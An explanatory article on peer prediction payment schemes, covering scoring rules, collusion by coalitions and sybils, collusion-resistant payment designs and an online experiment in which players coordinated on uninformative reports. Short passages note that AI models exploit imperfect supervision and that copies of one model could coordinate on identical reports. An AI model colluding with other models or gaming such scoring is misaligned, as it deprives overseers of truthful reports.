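# Collusion and coalition manipulation in peer prediction

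## How peer prediction pays raters and where coalitions enter

Peer prediction is a method of paying raters, human or AI, for observations and opinions that nobody can check against a correct answer. The organiser compares each rater's report with other raters' reports on the same item and sets the pay, in money or points, from that comparison. Economists developed the method for product reviews, grant panels and journal refereeing. Researchers have since applied it to crowd workers who label data, blockchains that need facts from the outside world, and language models. Because the pay depends only on the reports, raters who agree beforehand on what to say can raise their own pay or get a false answer accepted.

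### Why pay for reports that nobody can check

Forming an opinion and writing it down takes time, and the benefit goes to other people, so reviewers do too little of it. They also slant what they write because they like to be nice, fear retaliation or have a stake in the result. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) proposed using payments to address both problems. Their article appeared in a journal in 2005 and gave the method its name.

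Such payments are easy to design when the truth comes out later. For example, an organiser can compare a stock tip with the later price. Often no such check exists. A restaurant's quality may have no objective measure, and a product's breakdown rate has one that only the owners know. A committee member with a veto can make her own prediction about a candidate come true, and some outcomes arrive years too late to motivate anyone. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) gives a similar reason for using the method on AI. Strong supervision is often unavailable for difficult tasks, especially with frontier models, and models exploit imperfect supervision.

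Paying raters for agreeing with each other fails even in ordinary cases. Miller and colleagues give the example of a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers are satisfied 85% of the time if the product is good and 45% of the time if it is bad. A dissatisfied buyer has reason to think the product is bad, but she still expects the next buyer to be satisfied with 54% probability. If she is paid for matching the next report, she should report that she was satisfied.

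### How a report becomes a forecast

Peer prediction pays a rater for the forecast that her report implies. A rater's signal is what she privately observes about the item. The method assumes that raters have a common prior, meaning shared beliefs about how often each signal occurs and how strongly one rater's signal predicts another's, and that the organiser knows this prior.

The rater only has to report a signal. The organiser takes the report at face value and uses Bayes' rule to work out what somebody with that signal should expect another rater to say. The organiser then pays the first rater according to how well this forecast predicted another rater's report, called the reference report. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) compares the arrangement to a bet by one rater on what another will report.

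The payment for the forecast has to be a proper scoring rule: one under which a forecaster earns the most on average by stating her true belief. (It is strictly proper if every other forecast earns less.) A common choice is the Brier or quadratic rule. If the forecast gives each possible report x the probability q(x), and the reference report turns out to be s, the rule pays

2q(s) − Σ q(x)²

The first term rewards probability placed on the outcome that occurred. The second subtracts an amount that grows as the forecast becomes more lopsided. A forecaster who believes p and states q has an expected payment of 2Σ p(x)q(x) − Σ q(x)², which equals Σ p(x)² − Σ (p(x) − q(x))². Her statement affects only the last sum, which is zero when q = p, so honesty maximizes her expected payment. A false forecast lowers that payment by the squared distance between q and p. The survey *Recent Trends in Information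 Elicitation* notes that machine learning has the same objects, called loss functions.

A weather forecast is scored against the actual weather, but in peer prediction a rater is scored against another rater's report. Telling the truth is therefore guaranteed to be her best reply only if that reference rater tells the truth too. Miller and colleagues prove that this makes honest reporting a truthful equilibrium, in which everyone reports their signal and nobody gains by changing alone. Their example of a dissatisfied buyer shows how this differs from paying for agreement. Under the logarithmic rule, which pays the logarithm of the probability assigned to the reference rater's actual report, she expects −0.69 from honesty and −0.75 from claiming to be satisfied. The scores are negative, but the organiser can add a constant to every payment without changing anyone's incentives.

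Peer prediction relies heavily on the organiser's knowledge of the prior. Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, prove that some such assumption is unavoidable, because a payment rule that ignores how the raters' information is related cannot make truth-telling strictly the best reply in every setting. Their proof places one expert among raters who cannot tell the relevant cases apart. Those raters behave the same way in every case, so the same report is always a best reply for the expert, whatever she has seen.

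### An example with two signals

Han and Tao (2025), in *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size*, a paper they wrote with Grant Schoenebeck and Lirong Xia, give an example small enough to work through by hand. Each of 100 raters sees either h (high) or l (low). The prior probability of h is q(h) = 2/3. A rater who sees h expects any other rater to have seen h with probability q(h|h) = 0.8, and a rater who sees l expects another to have seen l with probability q(l|l) = 0.6. A report of h therefore becomes the forecast "80% h, 20% l", and a report of l becomes "40% h, 60% l". The Brier rule turns these into four payments:

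| | Peer says h | Peer says l |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater says h** | 0.92 | −0.28 |
| **Rater says l** | 0.28 | 0.68 |

The top left entry, for instance, is 2 × 0.8 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.92. Miller and colleagues score each rater against one reference rater, while Han and Tao average the payment over all the other raters. Averaging gives the same expected pay as picking one reference rater at random.

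Suppose the other raters are honest. A rater who has seen h expects 0.8 × 0.92 − 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.68 from reporting h and 0.36 from reporting l. A rater who has seen l expects 0.52 from reporting l and 0.20 from reporting h. Either lie lowers the expected payment by 0.32, which is the squared distance between the two forecasts. Weighted by how often each signal occurs, the expected payment for honest reporting is 0.627.

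The same table shows how much a rater gains by looking at the item. A rater who doesn't look does best to say h every time, which earns her an average of 0.52 against honest peers, about 0.107 less than she would earn by looking and reporting honestly. If the effort of looking outweighs that gain, the organiser can multiply all the payments by a factor large enough to make up for it. Honesty remains the best reply under any positive factor. Miller and colleagues also suggest scaling up the payments when a rater has an outside interest, such as a bribe from a vendor, until honesty is worth more to her than the outside gain.

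### What a crowd earns by ignoring its signals

Now let all 100 raters say h whatever they see. Every comparison lands in the top left cell and everyone earns 0.92, almost half as much again as the truth pays. Nobody wants to leave the arrangement either, since a lone rater who says l gets 0.28. Saying l in unison is also stable, and at 0.68 each it still beats honesty. (Reversing every signal, the one other simple strategy, would pay only 0.547.)

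In an uninformative equilibrium, raters ignore their signals and no rater gains by changing their report alone. The organiser learns nothing from these reports, however many come in. Waggoner and Chen show that such equilibria exist under any payment rule with a finite list of possible reports, including the Brier rule. Suppose the raters had no signals and only chose reports and collected payments. By Nash's theorem, this simpler game has an equilibrium, perhaps one in which players randomise. Raters who do have signals can play the same equilibrium and disregard what they have seen. A designer can still influence how much such an equilibrium pays, but only to a limited extent with a single reference report, because in two-signal settings at least one constant answer then always pays better than honesty (Jurca and Faltings, 2009, *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*).

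Scaling up the payments makes a lone liar lose more, but it doesn't deter the crowd, because its gain of 0.293 per person grows by the same factor. A crowd that always reports h also avoids the effort of looking.

Payments that sum to zero do somewhat better. In a scheme that Miller and colleagues describe, each rater receives her own score minus that of another rater whose score she cannot influence. If everybody reports h, each rater receives 0.92 and gives up 0.92, so the group makes no money. But honest raters also average zero, so when looking takes effort, raters who all report h without looking are still better off.

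### How coalitions differ

A coalition is a group of raters who follow a joint reporting plan. The extreme case is the crowd that always says h, which includes everybody. Jurca and Faltings argue that real coalitions tend to be smaller because some people report honestly on principle, some never hear of the plan or cannot be reached, and social or legal norms discourage others. Those who stay out make the plan less profitable. A member who always says h earns 0.92 when the reference report comes from a fellow member but only 0.52 on average when it comes from an honest rater, compared with 0.627 for reporting the truth. The plan is profitable only when enough others have joined, and Han and Tao calculate how many are needed.

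The difference between a full and a partial coalition can be even larger. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) studies sensors that report quantities, which are combined into an estimate that determines a credit. If every sensor adds the same amount to its reading, the credit rises by that amount and no peer score changes, because the readings agree with one another as well as before. A coalition that leaves out even one sensor moves its readings away from the rest and incurs a penalty in its peer scores. The penalty shrinks as the coalition grows and disappears only when every sensor joins. Collusion here can lower the peer scores but not raise them, so the coalition gains only through the credit, whereas in the h/l example it gains through the scores themselves.

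It also matters when the members talk. If they can only plan before they see the item, each of them still has to guess what honest raters will report. Han and Tao assume this kind of coalition and give the example of a labelling site that demands an answer within 30 seconds of showing the task. Members who can compare signals afterwards are much harder to deal with, because a rater who knows what her reference rater will report does best by matching it, whatever her own signal. Suppose she has seen l. If she learns that the reference rater will report h, reporting h pays her 0.92 and reporting l pays 0.28. If she learns that the reference rater will report l, reporting l pays 0.68 and reporting h loses her 0.28.

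Jurca and Faltings prove that if all the raters share what they saw, no payment rule can make honest reporting always pay more than lying. Suppose a rater knows what everyone else will report. For her to report honestly, reporting l must pay more than reporting h when she has seen l, and less when she has seen h. But the organiser sees the same reports from the others in both cases, so it can offer only one pair of payments, which can't meet both conditions.

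Plans also differ in complexity. A plan in which every member does the same thing needs little organisation; Jurca and Faltings imagine a public blog with an analysis of the payment rule and the most profitable answer. Giving members different roles is harder because someone has to identify the members before instructing them, and colluders may not want to leave that kind of trace. With the payments in the table, the coalition doesn't need roles because its members already earn the highest payment when everyone reports h. Roles become useful when the organiser stops rewarding unanimity and the coalition has to appoint a few dissenters. Jurca and Faltings show that if the whole crowd can coordinate in this way before seeing the item, no payment rule makes honesty the only equilibrium.

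Some plans benefit one member at another's expense, so they depend on side payments, transfers that compensate the loser. Suppose the organiser scores Ann against Ben, and Ben against an honest third rater. Ann and Ben agree to always report h. Ann earns 0.92 for certain, a gain of 0.293 over honesty. Ben averages 0.52, a loss of 0.107, so without a side payment he should refuse. If Ann can pay him an amount between 0.107 and 0.293, both earn more than they would by being honest.

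Miller and colleagues were unsure whether a pair like this could profit, but with these payments it can. Their proposed countermeasure, choosing the reference raters at random after the reports are in, works in this example. With 100 raters, Ann has a 1 in 99 chance of getting Ben as her reference rater, and the two can each expect to earn about 0.524, well below the expected payment for honest reporting. Miller and colleagues also suggest looking for suspicious patterns in the ratings and calling in an outside expert, which would bring back some of the checking that peer prediction was supposed to replace.

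Side payments are often awkward in practice. Jurca and Faltings point out that very small transfers are expensive to make, and that members of the news site Slashdot could not transfer their "karma" points. Sybils, which are several rater accounts controlled by one party, avoid this problem. Their owner cares only about the total, so if one account loses 0.107 and another gains 0.293, no money needs to change hands. Sybils are therefore a coalition with side payments. They are also easy to coordinate, because the owner knows what every account has observed before filing any report and can freely give each account a different role, and no member can defect. Jurca and Faltings note, however, that points and reputations may not add up as money does, since ten accounts with bad karma are not worth one with good karma.

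If a coalition includes every rater and its members can make side payments, no payment rule can prevent it from manipulating reports. Under any rule, some set of reports earns the highest total payment. The coalition submits those reports regardless of what its members observed, then splits the money.

The colluders discussed so far want money, so an organiser can stop them by making collusion unprofitable. Other raters care about the result. Jurca and Faltings cite press reports of authors who posted fake Amazon reviews to boost their own books or damage competing titles. If the outside gain is limited and the other raters are honest, the organiser can still set payments high enough that lying loses more than it gains. In the example, a rater who has seen l loses 0.32 by reporting h, multiplied by the organiser's scaling factor. A malicious rater, who wants to corrupt the result or the scores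 and does not mind losing pay, will not be deterred by this loss. Han and Tao leave malicious raters out of their analysis because a group with no interest in its own pay can find collusion worthwhile at any size. For these raters, the useful measure is how far a given number of them can shift the result or the pay of honest raters.

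## Payment rules that make unanimous lying unprofitable

Jurca and Faltings work out how far an organiser can make collusion unprofitable when each rater sees one of two signals. They start from an example in which ordinary payments fail badly, then compute the cheapest payments that resist a given kind of coalition.

### The plumber

Alice hires Bob, a plumber. Good plumbers do good work 90% of the time and bad ones 15% of the time, and everyone believes there is an 80% chance that Bob is good. Any customer therefore expects good work with probability 75%. After Bob finishes, Alice puts the next customer's chance of good work at 87% if hers was good and 39% if it was bad.

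A website pays Alice only if her report matches one other customer's report, called the reference report. A matching negative report earns $2.62 and a matching positive one earns $1.54. After good work, Alice expects 0.87 × 1.54 = $1.34 from telling the truth and 0.13 × 2.62 = $0.34 from lying. After bad work, she expects $1.60 from telling the truth and $0.60 from lying. She therefore expects to earn $1 more by telling the truth in either case, and no cheaper payments achieve this margin with one reference report.

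Averaged over good and bad work, an honest customer earns about $1.41. Customers who all report good work earn $1.54 each, and customers who all report bad work earn $2.62 each. Customers therefore earn the most by always reporting bad work, even though the plumber probably does good work.

### Why one reference report is not enough

Jurca (2007) proves in *Truthful Reputation Mechanisms for Online Systems* that with two signals and one reference report, some constant answer pays more than the truth, whatever the payment amounts.

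A positive report is coded as 1 and a negative one as 0. Let τ(r, n) be the payment for reporting r when n of the reference reports are positive. With one reference report, n is 0 or 1. Let D(n) = τ(1, n) − τ(0, n), which is how much more a rater gets for reporting 1 than for reporting 0.

1. Before she knows the reference report, a rater's expected gain from saying 1 is a weighted average of D(0) and D(1). The weight on D(1) is the probability she gives to a positive reference report.
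2. For honesty to be her best reply, this average must be negative when she has seen 0 and positive when she has seen 1.
3. Seeing 1 raises the weight on D(1), from 39% to 87% in the plumber example. The average can then go from negative to positive only if D(0) is negative and D(1) is positive.
4. So if the reference report is 0, saying 0 pays more, and if it is 1, saying 1 pays more. Nobody gains by leaving a crowd that always says 0, or one that always says 1.
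5. It also follows that none of the four payments exceeds the larger of the two payments for matching. A crowd that always gives the better-paid answer collects that amount every time. Honest raters sometimes disagree, so they average less.

### Choosing payments with a linear program

Jurca and Faltings therefore compare each report with several others. With N raters, each report has N − 1 reference reports, and the organiser has 2N payments to choose. They choose them with a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. It minimises what an honest rater expects to earn, subject to two conditions:

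Σ Pr[n|1] · (τ(1, n) − τ(0, n)) ≥ Λ

Σ Pr[n|0] · (τ(0, n) − τ(1, n)) ≥ Λ

Here Pr[n|1] is the probability that n of the other raters saw 1, given that this rater saw 1, and Λ is the minimum amount by which honest reporting must pay more than lying. The payments also cannot be negative, since most websites cannot fine their reviewers.

With four customers of the plumber, each has these expectations about the other three:

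| Positive signals among the other three | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **After bad work** | 0.418 | 0.230 | 0.117 | 0.236 |
| **After good work** | 0.026 | 0.039 | 0.236 | 0.700 |

Extra reference reports do not stop collusion by themselves. With Λ = 1, the cheapest solution pays only for unanimity. It pays 3.27 for a negative report when the other three are negative and 1.55 for a positive report when the other three are positive. The probabilities of these outcomes depend most on what the rater saw, so paying for them gives the strongest incentive for honesty per dollar. An honest rater now costs 1.15 instead of 1.41. But if all raters always report negative, they earn 3.27 each, so the incentive to collude is even stronger than before.

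The organiser then adds three constraints against collusion. The first makes τ(1, 0) larger than τ(0, 0), so that a lone dissenter gains when everyone else always reports 0. The second makes τ(0, N − 1) larger than τ(1, N − 1), so that a lone dissenter gains when everyone else always reports 1. The third ensures that when everyone else reverses their signals, a participant prefers to tell the truth after at least one of the two signals. The organiser solves the program twice, imposing the third constraint for a different signal each time, and keeps the cheaper solution.

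These constraints explain why the method needs at least four raters (N ≥ 4). For honesty to pay, there must be some count n₁ of positive reference reports at which saying 0 pays more, and some higher count n₂ at which saying 1 pays more. The constraint against always saying 0 excludes n₁ = 0, and the constraint against always saying 1 excludes n₂ = N − 1. That leaves 1 ≤ n₁ < n₂ ≤ N − 2, which has no solution when N < 4.

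With four raters the only choice is n₁ = 1 and n₂ = 2. The cheapest payments, which Jurca gives in his thesis, are:

| Positive reports among the other three | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater says 0** | 0 | 12.37 | 0 | ε |
| **Rater says 1** | ε | 0 | 6.29 | 0 |

A lone dissenter earns a token amount, ε. Any other report earns money only if it agrees with all but one of the others. Jurca and Faltings explain the idea using product reviews in *Truthful Opinions from the Crowds*. Even a good product has occasional defects, so honest reviews are rarely unanimous, and the organiser can reward the slight disagreement that honesty produces. Payments of this form exist for four or more raters, and a later online experiment tested this kind of rule on people.

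After good work, honesty earns 0.236 × 6.29 = 1.48 and lying earns 0.039 × 12.37 = 0.48, so the margin is exactly 1. After bad work, the margin is 2.11, which is more than the organiser asked for, because of the constraint against reversed reports. Without that constraint, payments of 7.11 and 5.42 would be enough.

An honest rater now averages 1.82, compared with 1.15 without protection. A cheaper option leaves unanimous lying stable but makes it pay slightly less than honesty. Its payments are 1.30, 4.52, 0 and 0 for saying 0, and 0, 0, 1.26 and 1.30 for saying 1. An honest rater averages 1.30, slightly more than she would get if all raters gave the same report.

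### Plans with different roles

These constraints cover only plans in which everyone does the same thing. Suppose three raters agree to always report 0 and the fourth agrees to always report 1. Each of the three then has exactly one positive report among her references, so she earns 12.37 under the 12.37 rule, while the fourth earns ε. The four collect about 37.1 in total, compared with about 7.3 for four honest raters.

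The plan is also stable. Any of the three would earn nothing by switching to 1. If the fourth switched to 0, she would lose ε, the same token payment that gives someone a reason to break from a unanimous group.

No choice of payments removes every plan of this kind. Honesty requires some number n₂ of positive reference reports at which saying 1 pays more than saying 0. Suppose n₂ + 1 raters always say 1 and the rest always say 0. Each rater who says 1 sees n₂ positive references and has no reason to change. If those who say 0 also have no reason to change, the plan is stable. Otherwise, one of them switches to 1, and the same check is repeated with one more positive report. The process ends in either a stable split or a stable plan where everyone says 1.

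Jurca and Faltings reply that the plan may never start. The dissenter would earn 1.82 if everyone reported honestly and gets almost nothing under the plan, so she should refuse unless she receives a side payment. They therefore aim to make honesty a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, meaning that no other equilibrium pays someone more without paying someone else less.

This gives only limited protection, because the raters can draw lots for the bad role. Each rater then has a three-in-four chance of receiving 12.37, for an average of 9.28, about five times the honest pay. Once the lots are drawn, no rater gains by breaking the agreement, and the raters don't have to pay each other.

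Another proposed rule pays ε for joining a unanimous crowd instead of opposing one. The dissenter then prefers to report 0 like the others, so the plan fails and the crowd becomes unanimous, earning only ε each. But she gives up very little by dissenting, so a small side payment could persuade her to continue.

For four raters, Jurca and Faltings conclude that this version leaves only three equilibria: honesty and the two constant answers. But their own plumber example has another, in which one rater always says 0 and the other three reverse their signals. The first rater averages 2.55 and the others 2.48, all well above the 1.82 for honesty, and none gains by changing alone. The constraint against reversed reports makes the first rater's role attractive, because it ensures that a rater who sees 0 while the others reverse their signals prefers to report 0. Raising the main payments to about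 14.07 and 6.57 removes this equilibrium. The paper does list this plan among those a designer must check when there are more than four raters.

### When some raters stay honest

If some raters are certain to report honestly, the organiser can try to make honesty a dominant strategy for the colluders, even without knowing who the honest raters are. This means that each colluder does best by telling the truth, whatever the other colluders report. A plan to lie then fails because every member would rather break it.

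For two colluders among the plumber's four customers, Jurca and Faltings give these payments:

| Positive reports among the other three | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater says 0** | 1.575 | 3.575 | 0 | 0 |
| **Rater says 1** | 0 | 0 | 2.203 | 0.943 |

Suppose Alice gets good work and has one partner in the coalition. If the partner reports 0, Alice expects a payment of 1.715 for telling the truth and 0.715 for lying. If the partner reports 1, she expects 1.138 for the truth and 0.138 for a lie. The truth pays 1 more in both cases, and the same is true after bad work. An honest rater is paid about 1.25 on average, only 0.10 more than under the cheapest rule without this protection.

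With three colluders out of four raters, no payments can do this. If both of Alice's partners say 0, she is unsure only about the honest rater's report, so the argument about a single reference report applies, and D(1) must be positive. If one partner says 1 and the other says 0, the same argument applies with every count one higher, so D(1) must also be negative, which is impossible.

Jurca and Faltings prove that, in general, no payment rule can make honesty a dominant strategy for colluders who make up more than half of the raters, because they have enough reports to offset the honest raters' reports. A rule can work when exactly half collude, as the example with two out of four shows, although the summary table in their paper puts the limit just below half.

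They generated 5,000 random settings with 5 to 25 raters to test how often the limit can be reached and how much that costs. In more than 96% of the settings, they found payments that withstand the largest coalition the theorem allows. Protection costs almost nothing when less than a third of the raters collude. Above a third, the cost rises exponentially, and they consider most payment rules that protect against coalitions of that size impractical.

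For larger coalitions, they pursue the weaker goal of making honesty the colluders' only equilibrium. The four-rater rule with ε for unanimity does not achieve this when only one rater is honest and the other three collude, although they claim it does. If the three colluders always report 0, each earns 12.37 whenever the honest customer reports good work, which she does three times in four. Each colluder therefore averages about 9.28 instead of 1.82. None of them gains by switching to 1, which pays nothing when two others report 0.

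The mistake comes from reusing a list of equilibria that assumes all four raters pursue their own pay. If they did, the fourth rater would also switch to 0, and everyone would earn ε. An honest rater doesn't switch, so she unintentionally becomes the dissenter.

Their general method avoids this error because it tests every plan the colluders could adopt, assuming the other raters are honest. But the computation grows exponentially with the number of raters, and their solver could not handle more than 15.

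### Sybils and the price of stopping them

The goal is different for sybils. Their owner cares only about the total payment across the accounts, so the organiser wants that total to be highest when the number of positive reports equals the number of positive signals the owner saw, regardless of which account files which report.

Payments can make lying unprofitable even if one owner controls all reports except one. Jurca and Faltings treat the owner's reports as a forecast of the one honest report. If r of the owner's reports are positive, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the honest report is also positive. The organiser sets the payments so that the owner's accounts together earn the score that a proper scoring rule gives this forecast.

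The organiser does not need to know which report is the honest one. If m reports are positive, either the honest rater sent one of them and the owner sent the other m − 1, or the owner sent all m. For each value of m, the organiser can adjust the payment for a positive report and the payment for a negative one, and these two amounts are enough to give the owner the right score in both cases.

These rules can be expensive for the organiser. Suppose Alice controls three of four accounts and sees good work three times. She expects the honest customer to report good work with probability 0.899. If she had seen good work only twice, the probability would be 0.858. The forecasts are so close that, under the Brier rule, misreporting one case as the other lowers her expected score by only about 0.0034. To make the lie reduce her expected payment by 1, the organiser would have to multiply the payments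 by about 300.

A linear program can find cheaper payments, but it has to work with the same small difference in beliefs. In *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments* (2007), Jurca and Faltings report that the cost grows linearly until the owner controls half of the reports and exponentially after that.

The result also assumes that every account has a real observation behind it, so it does not cover an owner who hired the plumber once and opened five accounts. The organiser must also choose the coalition size in advance. A rule that stops an owner with five accounts may let an owner with three profit from lying, because she has seen fewer signals and holds different beliefs. The authors expect this to matter little in practice.

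### What is possible against each coalition

Jurca and Faltings summarise their results by three features of the coalition:

| Who may collude | Can members have different roles? | Side payments? | What the organiser can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | No | No | Honesty is the only equilibrium or, more cheaply, a Pareto-optimal one |
| Everyone | Yes | No | Honesty is a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, never the only one |
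| Some | No | No | Honesty is the only equilibrium or a Pareto-optimal one |
| Some | Yes | No | The same, and often a dominant strategy if at most half collude |
| Some | Yes | Yes | The coalition as a whole earns most by reporting what it saw |
| Everyone | Yes | Yes | Nothing |

Some entries are less secure than others. The third row rests on simulations, with a proof left for later work. The rows for members with different roles and no side payments hold only if the designer checks every plan, because the paper's shortcuts miss some profitable plans.

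In the last row, the coalition picks the set of reports with the highest total payment and shares the money. Under the 12.37 rule, it sends exactly one positive report, whatever the four raters have seen. An organiser can at best make the total the same for every set of reports, in which case the coalition gains nothing by lying or by looking at the item.

All of these results also assume two possible signals, a common prior that the organiser knows, and raters who do not randomise. More signals make the program much larger. With 25 raters, the number of payments rises from 50 for two possible reports to 102,375 for a five-star scale. The organiser has to recompute the payments whenever public beliefs about the product change.

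### Making truth the best-paid equilibrium

Kong and colleagues allowed raters to randomise and worked out every equilibrium of ordinary peer prediction with one reference report and two possible signals. There are always between seven and nine equilibria, and in each, all raters follow the same strategy.

Three of these equilibria are honest reporting and the two constant answers, where raters give the same report whatever their signal. In another, raters ignore their signals and randomise. Reversing every signal may also be an equilibrium, depending on the payments. In the rest, raters always give the same report after one signal and randomise after the other. For example, suppose a restaurant satisfies between 40% and 80% of its customers, with every value in that range equally likely. Under the Brier rule, one equilibrium has dissatisfied customers always telling the truth and satisfied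 customers telling it 95.5% of the time.

Kong and colleagues leave these equilibria in place but make honesty pay more than any of them, in two steps. The first step is to choose the right scoring rule. For some priors, the best rule pays nothing for a mismatch, 1 for matching on the less predictable answer and a smaller amount for matching on the other. Honesty then pays more than every other equilibrium in which reports depend on signals, but equilibria in which everyone always gives the same answer may still pay more.

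The second step is to fine each rater whenever all the other raters give the same report. Her own report doesn't affect the fine, so her best reply never changes and the equilibria stay the same. Raters in a unanimous crowd always pay the fine, while raters in an honest crowd pay it only when all the others happen to agree.

With few raters, a rater's honest peers all agree too often. Among four honest customers of the plumber, any one customer's three peers all agree about 71% of the time, compared with about 4% for the 29 peers of a customer in a group of 30. For Kong and colleagues' method, 30 raters are enough in an example where between 50% and 90% of raters see a positive signal. With two raters, it is impossible to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium. The method also requires one signal to be more likely than the other beforehand, because otherwise the organiser cannot tell honest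 reports from reversed ones.

The guarantee compares honesty only with other equilibria, so it does not cover coalitions that can enforce an agreement among their members. Suppose 98 of 100 raters always say 0 and two always say 1. Every rater then has at least one peer who says 1, so nobody pays the fine. If matching on 0 pays 1 and a mismatch pays nothing, the group averages about 0.96 per person, which is more than honest raters earn if they disagree more than 4% of the time. This is not an equilibrium, because either of the two who say 1 would earn more by switching to 0, but the other 98 can easily afford to compensate them for not switching.

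Kong and colleagues state that they do not explicitly treat raters who make side payments or who coordinate after seeing their signals. They also do not consider a coalition in which only some raters collude and the rest are honest. Han and Tao later calculated how many members such a coalition needs to profit.

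## An online experiment in which players coordinated on uninformative reports

Theory does not determine which of several equilibria raters will reach. Miller and colleagues expected them to reach the truthful one, since raters can seldom communicate and many prefer to be honest. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested this in the first controlled online experiment on a peer prediction mechanism, using payment rules of the kind Jurca and Faltings designed.

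### The candy game

The players read a story about children trick-or-treating on Halloween. The children visit a house that is equally likely to be type A or type B. At a type A house, 20% of the candies are M&M's and the rest are gummy bears. At a type B house, 70% are M&M's. Each child secretly receives one random candy. A clown then asks all the children what they got and pays each child based on that child's claim and the others' claims.

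The candy is the signal and the claim is the report. Each player has a 45% chance of getting M&M's and a 55% chance of getting gummy bears. If a player gets M&M's, the chance that a given other player also got them rises to 59%. If she gets gummy bears, the chance that a given other player also got them rises to 66%.

Gao and colleagues recruited US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Workers there often expect requesters to reject their work if they misbehave, so the researchers stressed in the instructions that players could claim either candy and that the clown could not check. Players had to pass a quiz on the rules and could take part only once. The main experiment had 1,988 players and 861 games, but the researchers dropped 37 games because a player lost their connection.

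Each group stayed together for 20 rounds, or 30 in one treatment. Players could not communicate, but they saw the payment table and a history of earlier rounds, which showed the other players' claims only as totals. Everyone received $1 plus a bonus equal to their average payment per round.

### Four payment rules and a flat fee

In treatments 1 and 2, three players formed a group, and the payment depended on one reference report chosen at random from the other two:

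| Player's claim | Reference report | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **M&M's** | M&M's | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| **M&M's** | Gummy bears | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Gummy bears** | M&M's | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| **Gummy bears** | Gummy bears | 1.20 | 1.50 |

Honest players average 0.91 under the first rule and 0.98 under the second. Under both, a group earns more if everyone always makes the same claim. In treatment 1, claiming M&M's is clearly the best choice for such a group. In treatment 2, the researchers made the two claims pay equally, hoping that players who could not talk would fail to agree on one.

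Treatments 3 and 4 had groups of four and used payments meant to discourage collusion, which depended on all three of the other claims:

| M&M's claims among the other three | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Treatment 3: claims M&M's** | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.80 |
| **Treatment 3: claims gummy bears** | 0.80 | 1.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| **Treatment 4: claims M&M's** | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.15 |
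| **Treatment 4: claims gummy bears** | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

In treatment 3, as with the payments for the plumber's four customers, unanimity is unstable but a three-against-one plan is stable, paying 1.50 to each of the three and 0.90 to the fourth. In treatment 4, unanimity is stable but pays only 0.15, compared with an average of 0.50 for honesty.

A control group of 411 people played alone for a flat 0.90 per round and saw nobody else's claims.

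### Inferring strategies from claims

It is hard to infer a player's strategy from a single claim, because someone who gets M&M's and says so may be honest or may say "M&M's" every time. Gao and colleagues therefore used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for inferring something unseen from a series of visible actions.

The model describes a strategy by how often a player claims M&M's after getting M&M's and how often she claims them after getting gummy bears. A perfectly honest player's rates would be 100% and 0%. Each player starts with one of four strategies and, after every round, keeps it or switches with fixed probabilities. A computer searched for the strategies and switching probabilities that made the recorded claims most likely, then worked out the most likely sequence of strategies for each player.

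The researchers did not specify the model's strategies in advance, but most of the strategies they found with it were close to honesty or to a constant claim. In treatment 1, for instance, one strategy was to claim M&M's 99% of the time after getting them and 4% otherwise. The model assumes that players act independently, so it cannot represent a player reacting to her group. The researchers also used a simpler check, looking for games where every player's claims fitted one equilibrium from some round until the end, and got almost the same results.

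### What the players did

| Treatment | Average pay if all are honest | Actual average pay | Most common uninformative outcome | Games ending with everyone honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.91 | 1.13 | All claim M&M's: 46% of games | About 5% |
| **2** | 0.98 | 1.05 | All claim gummy bears: 36% | Under 4% |
| **3** | 0.91 | 0.87 | All choose roughly at random: 11% | None |
| **4** | 0.50 | 0.57 | All claim M&M's: under 2% | None |

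In treatment 1, the share of games in which everyone always claimed M&M's rose from 8% at the start to about 46% at the end. A third of the players used this strategy throughout, and another third switched to it. About 15% were honest in every round.

In treatment 2, 32% of players started out truthful, compared with 16% in treatment 1. Most of the truthful players in treatment 2 later stopped being truthful, and nearly all of those who stopped switched to claiming gummy bears.

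The payments in treatments 3 and 4 prevented unanimous lying. Fewer than 5% of the games in treatment 3 settled on a three-against-one plan, which is hard to arrange without talking. But no game in either treatment reached the truthful equilibrium.

Under flat pay, two thirds of the players were honest in every round, although they had no financial reason to be. (Some others seem to have claimed the opposite candy nearly every time, which earned them nothing extra.)

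The figures for whole games exaggerate the contrast between treatments, because a game counts as truthful only if all four players are honest. About 20% of the players in treatment 3 were honest throughout. If they were spread at random, only about one game in 600 would have four honest players, so the lack of truthful games among the 103 played is unsurprising. The share of individual players who were honest is a fairer comparison. It was 15%, 20% and 16% in treatments 1, 3 and 4, still far below the two thirds under flat pay.

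### How they coordinated without talking

The payment table and the history were enough for players to coordinate. In treatment 1, a player who has gummy bears should say so if both of the others are honest, because her reference report will be M&M's only 34% of the time. Claiming M&M's becomes the better choice once that chance passes 48%. If one of the other two always claims M&M's, the chance is 67%, and she can expect 1.04 from claiming M&M's and 0.60 from the truth. One player who always claims M&M's can therefore make it worthwhile for the whole group to stop being honest, and the others can see from the history that this player is doing so.

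The results suggest that players responded to their groups. By the end, about two thirds of players always claimed M&M's. If they had chosen independently, about 30% of the groups would have been unanimous, but 46% were.

In treatment 2, players got no hint from the payments about which claim to choose, but they did get one from the candy, because gummy bears were slightly more common and even an honest group claimed them more often. In the exit survey, players said they had deliberately chosen gummy bears once they realised that others were more likely to have them. Copies of one AI model may not even need a shared history to coordinate, since they are likely to choose the same report from the start.

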